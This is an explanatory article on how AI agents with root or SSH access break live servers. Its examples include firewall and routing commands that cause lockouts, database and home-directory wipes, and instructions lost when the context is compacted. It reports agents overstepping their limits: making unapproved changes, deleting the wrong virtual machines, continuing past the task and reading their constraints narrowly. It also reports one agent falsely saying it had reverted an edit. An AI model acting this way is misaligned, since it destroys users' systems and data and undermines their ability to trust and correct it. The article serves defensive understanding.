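# How AI agents with administrator access break live systems, including the connection they were told to keep

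## Agents that administer real machines, and what counts as a side effect

An AI agent is a language model that issues a command, reads the result and issues the next command, repeating this until it judges the task done. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and also to maintain the machines that run it by installing software, changing settings and restarting services. Much of this work needs administrator access, the right to change anything on a machine. With this access, an agent can repair a server in minutes, but it can also delete the server's data or lock out the people who run it without being asked.

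Such access has quickly become ordinary. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude, the company's AI model, enough access to take down an internal service, but that this level of access is now routine there. They say better training and safeguards have made a failure less likely, but the damage one failure could do keeps growing as agents become more capable and gain access to more systems. Agents with ordinary accounts also try to get around permission limits. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) documents agents on shared supercomputers that retry a command under `sudo`, the Linux command for running something with administrator rights, or that open a file to every user of the machine.

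### The agent loop

The model in an agent produces only text. A separate program, the harness, runs the commands the model writes, returns their output and enforces whatever permissions the user has set. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An agent doing a small server task works the same way.

Suppose a user types, "Find out what is filling the disk on this server." The harness puts this sentence in a longer prompt that also lists the available tools, describes the permissions in force and names the agent's working folder, then sends the prompt to the model. The model can reply with a message to the user or a request to use a tool, which on a server usually means a command an administrator would type. Here it requests `df -h`, which lists the disks and how full each one is. The harness runs the command, adds the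 output to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again. One disk is 96 percent full, so the model requests the sizes of the folders on it, and the next output points to an old 40-gigabyte log file. The model then writes to the user, "One old log takes up most of the space. Should I delete it?" Because this reply is a message and not a tool request, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

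Every command in this example only reads data. If the model had requested a command that deleted the log, the harness would have run it in the same way, unless there was a check such as a prompt asking the user for approval. The file would have been gone before the model received any output. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness built around this division of labor, in which the model proposes an action and the host software authorizes and executes it. The paper distinguishes an agent from a chatbot by its side effects. A wrong sentence from a chatbot does harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas the harness executes a wrong command at once. According to Bolin, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user.

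An instruction such as "do not drop my connection" enters the prompt as text for the model to read. The harness does not convert it into a rule that blocks commands. The model also usually runs on a different machine from the one it is working on. The Codex harness reaches the model by sending requests over the network to a model service, so the agent loop can continue only while both that connection and the connection to the server are working.

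### Administrator access, SSH and live systems

On Linux, which most servers run, an ordinary account can change little besides its own files. It can't alter the network settings, the firewall or other users' files. The administrator account, called root, has no such limits. An agent has the rights of the account that runs its commands, so an administrator who starts an agent as root, or lets it use `sudo` freely, gives it control of the whole machine, including the parts unrelated to its task.

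Most servers sit in data centers without a screen or keyboard, and administrators reach them through SSH, the standard encrypted protocol for logging in to a remote machine and running commands on it. A program on the server waits for connections, checks the user's key or password, and then carries commands in one direction and output in the other. An agent may run on the administrator's laptop and send each command through SSH, or the administrator may log in through SSH and start the agent on the server. In both cases, SSH is the management connection, the one used to administer the machine.

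Agents now edit SSH settings. TecMint, a training site for Linux administrators, teaches this in a course chapter called *Harden sshd_config with Claude Code*. TecMint warns that a faulty web server configuration usually makes the reload fail safely, but a faulty SSH configuration can stop all new logins after a restart.

The harm a mistake does depends partly on whether the machine is live. A live system is a machine or service in real use, where a change takes effect at once and may not be reversible. On a disposable copy, fixing the same mistake takes only as long as making another copy. In a support thread for the forum software Discourse, titled *Giving Claude Code read-only access to my self-hosted install?*, a member of the Discourse team recommends giving the agent a duplicate site with the sensitive data removed. The team member acknowledges that somebody must keep the duplicate's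 configuration in step with the original, and that some faults appear only on the original. Those faults are a large part of why people want to give agents live access, since the fault that most needs fixing often can't be reproduced on a copy.

The risk of live access is clearest when an agent can reach a database. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* describes how the company PocketOS lost a database this way in 2026. It also mentions that a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during an experiment in 2025. Replit's chief executive later said the company had restored the data. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude reached real systems although its instructions said it was working in a simulation.

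### Three kinds of side effect

A side effect is a change to the system that the task did not require and the user did not want. Both conditions are necessary. Restarting a web server may interrupt its visitors for a second, but the restart can be part of installing a new certificate. A task may not require leaving a temporary file behind, but most users would not mind it.

Some side effects involve things the user never mentioned. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset and said nothing about money. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month and duplicated several other services, without checking the size of the data or warning about the price. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30. Users also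 don't normally tell an agent not to delete their personal files. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wiped whole home directories in a handful of cases, which OpenAI called an honest mistake. The model was running in full-access mode, where commands run without a sandbox or approval, and had tried to overwrite the variable that holds the directory's location.

In other cases, the user names a target and the agent damages things outside it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from internal use in which a user authorized the deletion of three remote virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. The agent could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it substituted three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working folders by force. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them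 might be lost. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes a report that Google's Antigravity agent erased an entire drive after a user asked it to clear a project's cache.

The limits of a task are not always stated. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to create a restricted account reachable over SSH, using a request they had slightly reworded to bring out unsafe behavior. The agent enabled password logins for the whole machine, which weakened the protection of every other account. The request did not forbid this, but the researchers count it as a violation because users expect agents to respect unstated limits. They argue that listing every such limit in advance is infeasible, so they rely on human annotators or automated evaluators to decide what the user would have accepted.

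An explicit constraint, meaning a stated limit on how the agent may do the task, removes most of that guesswork. Damage that the constraint ruled out is the hardest kind to excuse. Al Hasan and Biswas give the example of a developer who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent edited an existing configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent reported that it had reverted the edit, but the edit was still there. Someone could still argue that the edit was allowed because a configuration file is not code, but that argument does not excuse the false report.

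### Accidents and attacks

In the cases covered here, the user's request is honest and the material the agent reads contains no planted instructions. Much writing on agent security instead deals with prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output and the agent follows them. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates threats that arise from flaws inside the agent from threats that an external adversary starts. A filter that searches incoming text for hostile instructions will find nothing to block when a well-meaning user asks for a tidier server.

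Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* further divides the accidents into what the company calls overeager behavior, in which the agent understands the user's goal but takes steps the user never authorized, and honest mistakes, in which it misjudges what a command will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. In one incident from the company's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches," meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job," and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else.

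Jones and colleagues use the term "unintended behavior" only for harm that an agent takes deliberate steps toward, judging by its written reasoning. They exclude slips such as clicking Delete instead of Save, which they expect better models to stop making. That restriction suits research into problems that greater capability will not fix. It is of little use to a server's owner, who has lost the same files either way, so the definition of a side effect given above is based on what happened to the machine.

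OpenAI drew up an early list of such accidents in May 2025, when it released a cloud version of Codex. Each task ran in its own container, an isolated environment that held the user's code and had no internet access while the model was in control. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes further mistakes that would become possible without this isolation. With network access, the agent might accidentally send so many requests that they resembled an attack meant to overload a service, or destroy data in a remote database. On a user's own computer, it might destroy data in any directory it could write to, or misconfigure the device.

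OpenAI wrote the list as a set of hypotheticals, but Codex CLI, which it had launched a month before, already met one of the conditions because it works on the user's own machine. The home directories wiped in 2026 are examples of the list's item on destroying local data. The database losses at Replit and PocketOS, which involved other companies' agents, match the item on remote data. Misconfiguring the device, which sounds like the mildest item, can leave nobody able to correct the error when the device is a remote server.

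### The connection the user asked to keep

A user asks an agent working on a remote server over SSH to change the network settings, perhaps to tighten the firewall, and adds, "Do not drop my connection." The agent runs a command that looks routine, and the connection drops. Enabling a firewall can cause this. VPSDime warns its hosting customers that several common firewalls block incoming connections as soon as someone enables them, unless a rule already allows SSH. The result is a lockout, in which the machine still runs and may keep serving websites, but its administrator can no longer log in.

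The constraint in this example, to keep the connection, leaves little to interpret, because a connection that no longer carries commands has dropped. By contrast, "clean up" can mean several things, and people may disagree over whether a settings file counts as code. Somebody can check for a violation by trying to log in, so annotators don't have to work out what the user meant.

The lockout also prevents agents from recovering as they do from other errors. When an agent misspells a setting, it can read the error message and correct the setting with its next command. After a lockout, the agent receives no output and its commands do not reach the machine, so it cannot repair the fault even if it knows the cause. Server-management software without a language model has the same weakness. Laravel Forge, which administers servers for its customers, needs a firewall rule that lets it in. In *Deleted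 SSH firewall rule*, Laravel explains that Forge cannot connect to re-create this rule once it is deleted. The customer has to enter the machine through the hosting provider and add the rule by hand.

*My AI Locked Me Out of My Own Server*, by Phil Rentier Digital, is a developer's first-hand account of losing access to a rented server because of an agent. The developer asked the agent for an audit, received seven findings and approved action on two. Within thirty seconds the agent had made seven changes, none of them approved, and had restarted SSH with a faulty configuration that kept the service from starting. An automation tool still running on the server let the developer read the faulty line but lacked the administrator rights to correct it. The repair took two hours and went through the provider's remote console, which the developer had never tested. The agent wrote the script that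 typed the repair command into the console, which it could do only because it was not running on the server it had locked the developer out of. The lockout was damage outside the assigned scope, since the developer had never told the agent to preserve the connection. A rule added afterward to the agent's standing instructions forbids it to modify SSH directly.

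## How a routine command cuts the agent's own connection

An SSH session depends on several separate parts of the server. The server needs a working network interface, which attaches it to the network, and a route, which determines where it sends its replies. Its firewall has to let the user's packets in. A login service has to answer new connections and check each user against a stored key or password. An agent with administrator access can break any of these with a command people run every day for good reasons.

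Lockouts differ in how soon anybody notices them. In an immediate lockout, the open session stops working as soon as the command takes effect. A delayed lockout stays hidden until the user disconnects, because the open session keeps working while the server rejects every new login.

| Part of the server | Command that can break it | Open session | New logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network interface | `ip link set eth0 down` | Stops at once | Fail |
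| Route or VPN | `wg-quick up wg0`, sending all traffic into a tunnel that doesn't work | Stops at once | Fail |
| Firewall rules | `ufw enable`, with no rule for SSH | May stop or survive | Fail |
| Table of open connections | `systemctl restart docker`, behind a firewall that drops unknown packets | May stop | Work if a rule admits SSH |
| Login service | `systemctl restart ssh`, with a faulty configuration | Normally survives | Fail |
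| Stored keys | `scp -r . host:`, from a folder open to every user | Survives | Fail for users who log in with a key |

### Interfaces and routes

Administrators often restart a network interface by switching it off with one command and on again with the next. This is harmless at the machine's own keyboard. But an agent working over SSH waits for each command's output before sending the next, and once the interface is off, no output can leave the server, so the command to switch it back on never reaches the server. Putting both commands on one line at least gets them to the server before the connection drops.

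A bad route has the same effect. *How I almost lost access to the Oracle Cloud server* (annimon, 2025) describes setting up a tunnel with WireGuard, a VPN program, and mistakenly sending all the server's traffic through a closed port. The SSH connection closed immediately and every service on the machine stopped responding. Restarting the server from Oracle's control panel didn't help. annimon traced this to a service enabled earlier in systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines. That service presumably brought the tunnel up again. No agent took part, but an agent would start a tunnel with the same command, `wg-quick up wg0`.

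Tailscale is a VPN that joins machines into a private network, and many administrators reach their servers only through it. The command `tailscale down` disconnects the machine, after which, as Tailscale explains, it cannot reach other devices over that network. An agent that runs the command while cleaning up unused services cuts any SSH session made over Tailscale.

### The firewall and its table of open connections

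The Linux kernel compares each incoming packet with a list of rules and applies the first one that matches. A packet that matches no rule gets the default policy, usually accept or drop. The program `iptables` edits these lists, called chains, directly, while `ufw` is a simpler tool that writes the rules for the user. The kernel also keeps a table of open connections, and most firewalls include a rule that admits any packet belonging to one of them. This rule lets a session continue even after the firewall would no longer allow it to start.

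Debian's *ufw* (2023), the tool's manual, warns that running `ufw enable` clears the firewall's chains and may drop existing connections such as SSH. An older version said that SSH would drop, but a developer changed the wording after KarlGoetz objected in *"ssh will drop" is inacurate* that this was by no means certain.

In a chat log attached to Launchpad's *ufw should detect if the command being given will cut off SSH*, a user ran `sudo ufw default deny` over SSH and immediately lost the connection. A developer replied that `ufw` avoids clearing the chains when it can just add a rule, but has to clear them to change the default policy. Adding a rule and changing the default policy can therefore carry different risks, even if both look equally minor.

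The other outcome appears in a question that ykostov posted on the forum of the hosting company DigitalOcean. After setting up `ufw` with a rule for port 4000, ykostov ran `ufw status` before closing the terminal. The output shows the firewall active, with only port 4000 open. SSH normally uses port 22. The open SSH session still worked, but the firewall was already blocking new ones, so the next login failed.

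Clearing firewall rules can do as much damage as adding them. `iptables --flush` deletes the rules but leaves the default policy in place. If that policy is to drop, the machine then drops every packet, including those from open sessions, because the rule that admitted them is gone. Mahdi Activ, in *ufw reload dose not solve problem caused by iptables flush*, reported that `ufw` blocked all connections after a flush, and that reloading or enabling it didn't help. Debian's manual for the framework behind `ufw` describes a safer command, `flush-all`, which also resets the policy to accept.

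An open connection can fail even when nobody has changed the firewall. SAM, a bot that manages coding agents, describes a case on newly rented virtual machines in *SAM's Journal*, its product's development blog. A setup script set each machine's firewall to drop traffic by default and relied on the rule for open connections to let replies in. The setup then restarted Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. According to SAM, the restart rebuilt part of the machine's networking and invalidated the entries in the table of open connections. Replies to the machine's own requests no longer matched any rule, so the firewall silently dropped them. For about six minutes, the control server could not tell that the machine was running.

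The explanation is plausible, and the six-minute gap disappeared after SAM fixed the firewall. But at about the same time, SAM also fixed a monitoring program that kept reusing dead connections for up to 90 seconds, so the journal doesn't show how much of the delay each fault caused. A script, not a model, restarted Docker, and the lost connections carried web traffic, not SSH. The case still matters for agents because an SSH session passes through the same table, and someone who approves a Docker restart has little reason to think of it as a network change.

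SAM's script also shows why the order of commands matters. It first set the default policy to drop, then added the rule that admits open connections. When a script runs these commands on the server, the second follows the first within a fraction of a second. If an agent sent them one at a time over SSH, the first would cut the connection before the second could arrive.

### The login service and the stored keys

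The program that answers SSH logins is called `sshd`. According to its OpenBSD manual page, it starts a separate process for each connection to handle the login, commands and data. An open session therefore doesn't need the original process. When an administrator restarts the SSH service, systemd normally stops only the process that listens for new connections, and existing sessions continue. If the configuration contains an error, the listening process fails to start again, and people already logged in may not notice.

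The delay between the change and the lockout can be much longer. MajorsHouse, a private wiki on server administration, records a fault in the order systemd started SSH and Tailscale on several Ubuntu servers. In June 2026 the maintainers found one server that was working normally but would have lost SSH at its next reboot. An automated setup procedure had kept reintroducing the fault after they thought they had fixed it. Weeks could pass before a fault like this locks anyone out, and by then nobody may connect the lockout to the change.

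Some settings end a session but don't stop the user from logging back in. The software company CIQ describes a systemd security setting that terminates sessions after 15 minutes of apparent inactivity, which can include a single task that runs for longer than that. SSH keepalive messages don't prevent it. An agent that applied this setting while hardening a server would violate "do not drop my connection," though the user could log in again immediately. ykostov's firewall did the opposite, keeping the connection but removing access. A user who gives this instruction presumably cares most about being able to get back in, which the instruction doesn't cover.

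The server also checks stored keys only at login. rezhajul (2026) retells the case of someone who copied a folder to a server with `scp`, a standard file-copying command. The local folder's permissions let every user read and change it, and `scp` applied the same permissions to the home directory on the server. OpenSSH refuses key logins when other users can change the home directory, because they could tamper with the keys, so the next login failed. The owner could repair the permissions only because the server also offered WebDAV, a way of managing files over the web. Copying files is among an agent's most routine tasks, and the command contains no reference to SSH settings or keys.

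### Tightening a firewall without dropping the session

Some users tell agents to protect their access. On the forum network Lemmy, a user named Hazzard describes having an agent configure the network on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, with no screen attached. Hazzard kept reminding it, "maybe don't lock us out of connecting to this thing over the network." The agent switched off a security feature for a test and didn't restore it until asked, but Hazzard reports no lockout. The following example is invented, but its commands behave as their documentation describes.

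A user tells an agent, "Tighten the firewall, but do not drop my SSH session." The agent runs on the user's laptop and sends commands to the server over SSH. Another administrator had earlier moved SSH on this server from port 22 to port 2222.

1. The agent runs `ufw status verbose` and learns that the firewall is off. This command only reads.
2. It runs `ufw default deny incoming`, which sets the policy for packets that match no rule. Since the firewall is still off, this blocks nothing yet.
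3. It runs `ufw allow OpenSSH` to protect the session, and the command succeeds. The name "OpenSSH" stands for a ready-made profile that opens port 22. As KernelHost's *Setting up the UFW firewall without locking yourself out* points out, the profile is no use on a server with a different SSH port.
4. It runs `ufw enable`. The tool warns, "Command may disrupt existing ssh connections," and waits for a yes or no. Nobody is there to type one, so the command hangs until the harness stops it.
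5. It runs `ufw --force enable`, which skips the question. The firewall starts with port 22 open and port 2222 closed.

If clearing the chains drops the connection, the agent receives no further output. If the session survives, the agent sees that the firewall is active and correctly tells the user that the SSH session stayed up. The user discovers the lockout only after logging out and trying to log back in.

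A test login before the end of the task should catch this, but only if it opens a new connection. MIT CSAIL's *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, a guide for users of the computer science laboratory's machines, recommends a common setup in which the user logs in once and every later SSH command reuses that connection. A test login would then travel over the old connection and succeed for the same reason the session survived. In CSAIL's sample configuration, the shared connection closes after 30 minutes without use, and the lockout would appear only then. A more direct check is `ufw show listening`, which lists the ports where programs are waiting for connections and the rules that affect each one. It would have shown port 2222 with no rule allowing connections to it.

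The warning in step 4 exists because people have made this mistake for years. The Launchpad request for a warning followed the chat user's lockout. Someone using the pfSense firewall system made a similar request, *Warn the user if they attempt to disable SSH from the menu*, after typing 14 instead of 13, answering "y" and having to find a console cable to get back in. Tailscale also warns users before disconnecting. The program waits five seconds so that they can cancel, according to Ali's note on the change, *cmd/tailscale/cli*.

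These warnings are written for a person at the keyboard. If a harness returns output only after a command finishes, the model reads Tailscale's warning after the five seconds have passed, or never reads it because the connection has dropped. Both tools also have an option to skip the warning so that automated scripts don't stall, and KernelHost tells script authors to use `--force` for this reason. An agent that learned administration from such scripts may well skip the warning from the start.

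### The server audit

In the lockout that Phil Rentier Digital describes, an agent broke more than one of these parts at once after a server audit. The developer had approved turning off a setting for displaying graphical programs over SSH and stopping a program that was using too much memory. The agent made seven other changes. It forbade root logins, emptied root's file of accepted keys, capped the number of login attempts, set a time limit for logging in, restricted SSH to two named users, blocked another account from logging in, and restarted SSH.

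The service failed to start because the agent had put the time limit inside a block of the configuration that applies only to particular users, where OpenSSH doesn't allow that setting. The command `sshd -t` checks the configuration without restarting anything and would have found the error. Even without this error, root would have been locked out, because the agent had forbidden root logins and deleted root's keys.

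During the two-hour recovery, the developer first tried to connect through Tailscale, which reached the server but failed with the same error because the login service was still down. The developer then used the automation tool to save a repair script on the server, but only root could run it. The hosting provider's remote console did not handle the developer's French keyboard correctly, so letters came out garbled and the developer could not type a slash. Two other methods of sending keystrokes failed in the same way. The agent's script avoided the problem by sending each character's code instead of its position on the keyboard. Its first attempt failed because the console accepted only one connection at a time and another program was using it. The second attempt ran the repair script.

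The developer now advises having a second SSH session open before anyone changes the configuration. OpenSSH's design supports this, since an open session doesn't depend on the listening process. Without administrator rights, though, the spare session would be no more help than the automation tool was.

All of this comes from one blog post, which includes some commands and error messages but no complete log. Parts of it are hard to reconcile, since the developer writes that the automation tool ran commands directly on the server, and later that it ran inside a container, which would not normally be able to read the server's SSH configuration. The reported configuration error would stop the service, so the cause of the lockout is more credible than some details of the rescue. Willison (2025) quotes a shorter report with even less detail to check, from the programmer Steve Yegge, who gave an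 agent access to live systems on Google Cloud and said it "promptly wiped a production database password and locked my network." Yegge doesn't explain there what the agent had changed, how he recovered or whether he had told it to keep a connection open.

### Losing the machine or losing the model

The repair is often a single command. In the firewall example, `ufw allow 2222/tcp` would let the user back in if the agent could still send it. The agent's options after a lockout depend on where its harness runs.

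An agent running on the user's laptop loses its connection to the server but not to the model, so it can still explain the fault to the user and look for another way in, as the agent in the server audit did. The error message helps narrow down the cause. "Connection refused," which the developer saw in that case, usually means that the server is reachable but no login service is answering. A firewall set to deny packets ignores them without replying, so the SSH client waits until it times out.

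An agent running on the server reaches its model over the server's own network, so a fault in the interface or the route cuts that link too. The harness may still be running with full administrator rights, but the model can no longer send it commands. A tunnel like annimon's, which took over all the server's traffic, would cut an agent off from its model in this way.

A firewall fault is less severe for an agent on the server. By default, `ufw` blocks incoming connections and allows outgoing ones, so the agent can still reach its model after new SSH logins have become impossible. In principle it could correct the rule itself, but it would first have to notice the fault, and the commands it runs on the server still succeed.

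The agent's process would also have to keep running after the user's session ends. Storey, a developer who works with Claude Code on remote machines, lost the agent's session whenever the network connection died, and had to find other tools to keep it running. Anthropic's desktop application avoids this by starting the agent's engine on the remote machine, where it keeps running after the SSH link drops. But permission prompts appear on the user's own computer, and the engine waits until the user answers. If the command that would restore the link needs approval, the engine can't run it, because the user's answer can't reach the engine until the link is restored.

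Restarting the machine from the provider's control panel may undo a change that was only in memory, such as switching off a network interface. It won't undo `ufw enable`, which also turns the firewall on at every later start. Somebody then needs another way in, such as the provider's console, unless the agent had set the change to reverse automatically.

### The command that never returns

When a connection dies without a closing message, the SSH client can't distinguish a broken link from a slow command, so it keeps waiting for output. The harness waits for the SSH client to finish, and the model gets no new input until the harness has a result. Meanwhile, the agent appears to the user to be working.

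The problem is older than AI agents. Cole's *Configure SSH client ServerAliveInterval to save build minutes when network interruptions* reported it in automated software builds on Bitbucket, where an interruption during a long remote task could leave both ends waiting while the customer used up paid minutes. Cole asked for a setting that makes the SSH client regularly check whether the server still answers and disconnect if it doesn't. SynapseAI's *Session appears stuck when bash command disrupts network connectivity*, an automated summary of a bug report about Claude Code, describes the same symptom in an agent. It proposes that the model warn the user before running a command that disrupts the network and that the software detect the lost connection. The summary includes no log or account of the incident, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the fact that somebody reported the symptom.

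In MajorsHouse's *Claude Desktop MCP Mass-Disconnect After Blocking SSH Reboot* (2026), a user asked Claude Desktop to reboot a remote machine over SSH. The application reached its tools through five helper programs, for running commands, reading files, handling mail and so on. MajorsHouse argues that the rebooting machine never closed the SSH session properly, that the command tool hung, and that the hang apparently spread until the application shut down its connections to all five helpers. The remote machine came back without trouble, but the assistant had no tools until the user quit and reopened the application.

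The logs support part of this. All five helpers disconnected within 35 milliseconds, which points to a single cause inside the application rather than five separate failures. The evidence that the reboot was that cause is much weaker. MajorsHouse says only that a command approved at 00:41 was "likely" the reboot, and converts the time of the disconnection to 00:10, half an hour earlier. Either that conversion is wrong or something else disconnected the helpers. The write-up, which credits Claude as a co-author, notes that the two logs use different time zones but never reconciles them.

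The suggested precautions are sound whatever happened that night. One is to schedule the reboot for a minute later, so that the SSH command finishes and the session closes before the machine goes down. Another is to have the SSH client check the connection every five seconds and give up after two failures, which limits the wait to about ten seconds. The agent then gets an error message instead of no response, but it still has no access to the machine and may try again.

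### Retries that lock out other people

MIT CSAIL warns that agents usually treat a failed connection as temporary and retry. The laboratory requires each user to confirm a login with DUO, a second check that the agent can't complete. Repeated failures trigger `sshguard`, a program that blocks the address they come from. The first block lasts two minutes and the length doubles each time, so a tenth block would last about 17 hours.

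The block applies to the network address, not the user's account. Computers in an office often share one public address, so a single agent caught in a loop can lock out everyone there. This can happen even if the agent has changed nothing on the server. Login credentials can expire during a long task, which looks to the agent like any other failed login and can start the same loop.

CSAIL instructs agents to stop after a failed connection and ask the user to log in again, and not to try another of the laboratory's machines or fall back on a password. A user who is already blocked should stop the agent before asking the staff for help, because an agent still retrying will trigger a new, longer block almost immediately. CSAIL runs the servers, so its description of the blocking is reliable, but it gives no figures on how often agents have caused it.

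An agent can also trigger a limit without a failed login. The command `ufw limit ssh/tcp`, which Debian's manual recommends as protection against password guessing, makes the firewall refuse any address that attempts six or more connections within 30 seconds. An agent that opens a new SSH connection for each command can reach that number in ordinary work and get blocked by the rule it just added. CSAIL's shared connection avoids this because later commands reuse the open connection.

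## Why an agent breaks a constraint it was given

Telling an agent "do not drop my connection" makes some commands less likely but none impossible. Anthropic's engineers use this distinction to explain how they contain Claude. A sandbox can set a hard limit on what an agent reaches, but system prompts and training only influence what it tends to do, because a model's output is probabilistic.

Instructions do influence an agent's behavior. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a limited release in 2026, Anthropic ran more than 100 coding tasks with and without a paragraph of extra instructions. The instructions were to stop and ask whenever something was unclear, and to run nothing destructive without approval. Mythos Preview and two older Claude models all behaved better with the paragraph. During training, however, Mythos Preview sometimes got around blocks in its environment,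 and Anthropic found that telling it not to did not always work.

An agent can break an instruction for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Repeating "do not drop my connection" helps if the agent's prompt no longer contains the sentence, but not if the agent still has it and doesn't know that `ufw enable` will close its port.

### The agent does not foresee the effect

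The instruction "Do not drop my connection" specifies a result, so the agent has to predict which commands would drop the connection. In the earlier firewall example, the agent tried to obey by opening port 22, but the session was using port 2222.

During an Anthropic test on a real website, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. To follow the instruction, the model had to know which click would submit the form, but it expected another confirmation page first.

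The same lack of foresight can destroy far more than a form. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev, a developer, moved a new website onto the infrastructure of an existing one. Claude advised against combining the two, but Grigorev wanted to avoid the cost and trouble of a separate setup. He used Terraform, a tool that builds or destroys whole groups of servers, networks and databases. Terraform relies on a state file that lists everything that currently exists. Grigorev forgot to upload this file, so Claude created duplicates of existing infrastructure.

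Grigorev stopped the work halfway, had Claude identify the duplicates, and then uploaded the missing file. He expected Claude to continue removing duplicates. Claude followed the file instead and ran a Terraform "destroy" operation to rebuild the setup correctly. The file also described the older site, so the operation deleted both sites, a database holding two and a half years of records, and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon support helped him restore the data within about a day.

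An agent can fail to foresee the effects of its actions even when the information it needs is easy to get. Nothing in this account suggests that Claude meant to damage the older site. Tom's Hardware compares it to a junior administrator who doesn't know what the second site is for. The comparison is a little generous, because the file listed that site's resources and Claude could have read the list with one command before destroying anything.

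The best sign that an agent misjudged a command's effect is a wrong prediction it made before running the command. For example, it may have written "this removes only the duplicates" before an operation that also removed the older site. If it had predicted that the older site would be removed too, some other explanation must apply.

### The agent reads permission broadly

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 attributes most of the model's misaligned behavior in coding work to a mix of overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions. The model treats any action as allowed unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously ruled it out. For example, most people would take a request to delete three named machines to mean that the others should be left alone, but GPT-5.6 does not always interpret instructions this way.

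The case of the three virtual machines is OpenAI's clearest example. The agent searched only one namespace (one of the sections a computer system divides its names into) for the machines the user had named. When it didn't find them, it could have searched elsewhere or asked, but it cleaned up three other machines instead. It stopped after the user objected, which fits OpenAI's explanation because an objection is an explicit prohibition.

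Other explanations also fit. The agent may have chosen other machines to get around the problem of the missing names, or it may have misjudged the target, believing that these were the same machines under new names. OpenAI published a short summary, written by its automated monitor, that lists what the agent did but doesn't explain why it picked those three machines.

Lists of prohibitions can also fail because an agent may treat anything they omit as permitted. In another Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal reports that the model's instructions barred steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip, which the police system flagged as spam. Based on the transcript, Anthropic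 believes the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

An agent can also read an explicit constraint too narrowly. In its review of Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic lists cases of the model rationalizing its way around an explicit constraint "on narrow semantic grounds." On a server, an agent told "do not drop my connection" could block every new login and consider the instruction followed because the open session stays up. The agent that edited a configuration file after a developer had told it not to modify existing code may have similarly reasoned that the file didn't count as code.

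Models from more than one company have this habit. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, interpreted users' permissions "excessively liberally" during early internal use. An agent that reads permission broadly may mention the limit in its written reasoning and conclude that the limit doesn't cover the action. If the agent instead failed to foresee an effect of its action, it makes no such argument, because it saw no conflict.

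### The agent continues after the task is done

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, posted one of the first widely read accounts of an agent damaging a computer. He had written a small program that let Claude run commands from his laptop. He asked Claude to find his desktop computer on the local network and log in over SSH, then walked away.

Shlegeris had asked the agent only to find the desktop and log in. After doing so, it examined the system and began upgrading its software, including the kernel, the core of the operating system. Later it edited the settings of the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. Shlegeris came back after about ten minutes, saw what was happening and let it continue because he was amused. The computer then failed to start.

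Shlegeris shares responsibility for the last part of the damage because he chose not to interrupt. But the agent began the upgrade without him, and logging in did not require it. The model was also much weaker than current ones, so the incident is evidence that the behavior is old but does not show that it is common today.

The agent loop lets an agent continue past its task because a simple harness can't independently detect when the task is complete. It treats an agent that has finished and started an upgrade the same as one that is still working on the task. On a remote server, each additional command could cut the connection, when the user thinks the risky part is over.

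A recent complaint about Codex sounds similar. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger blames an agent running a GPT-6 model for more than $10,000 in costs after a request to reboot a server. The report is unverified, and even if it is accurate, the cause depends on the order of events. If the reboot succeeded and the agent then kept making changes, it continued past the end of its task. If the reboot failed and the agent did the damage while trying to repair it, the agent was responding to an obstacle.

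### The instruction drops out of the context

Each command and its output lengthen the prompt, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out "do not drop my connection," the model chooses its next command without that instruction. The user can still scroll up and see the instruction, so nothing on the screen suggests that it is missing from the model's prompt.

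Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, blamed compaction for the loss of much of her email in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. She had asked it to suggest emails to delete or archive, and to do nothing until she approved. According to her posts, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages without asking. Her orders to stop, sent from her phone, had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

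She said that the real inbox contained far more text, which triggered compaction, and that the summary lost her instruction. This explains the difference between the two inboxes, but not why her orders to stop didn't work, because those were new messages rather than old text to be summarized. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and carried on.

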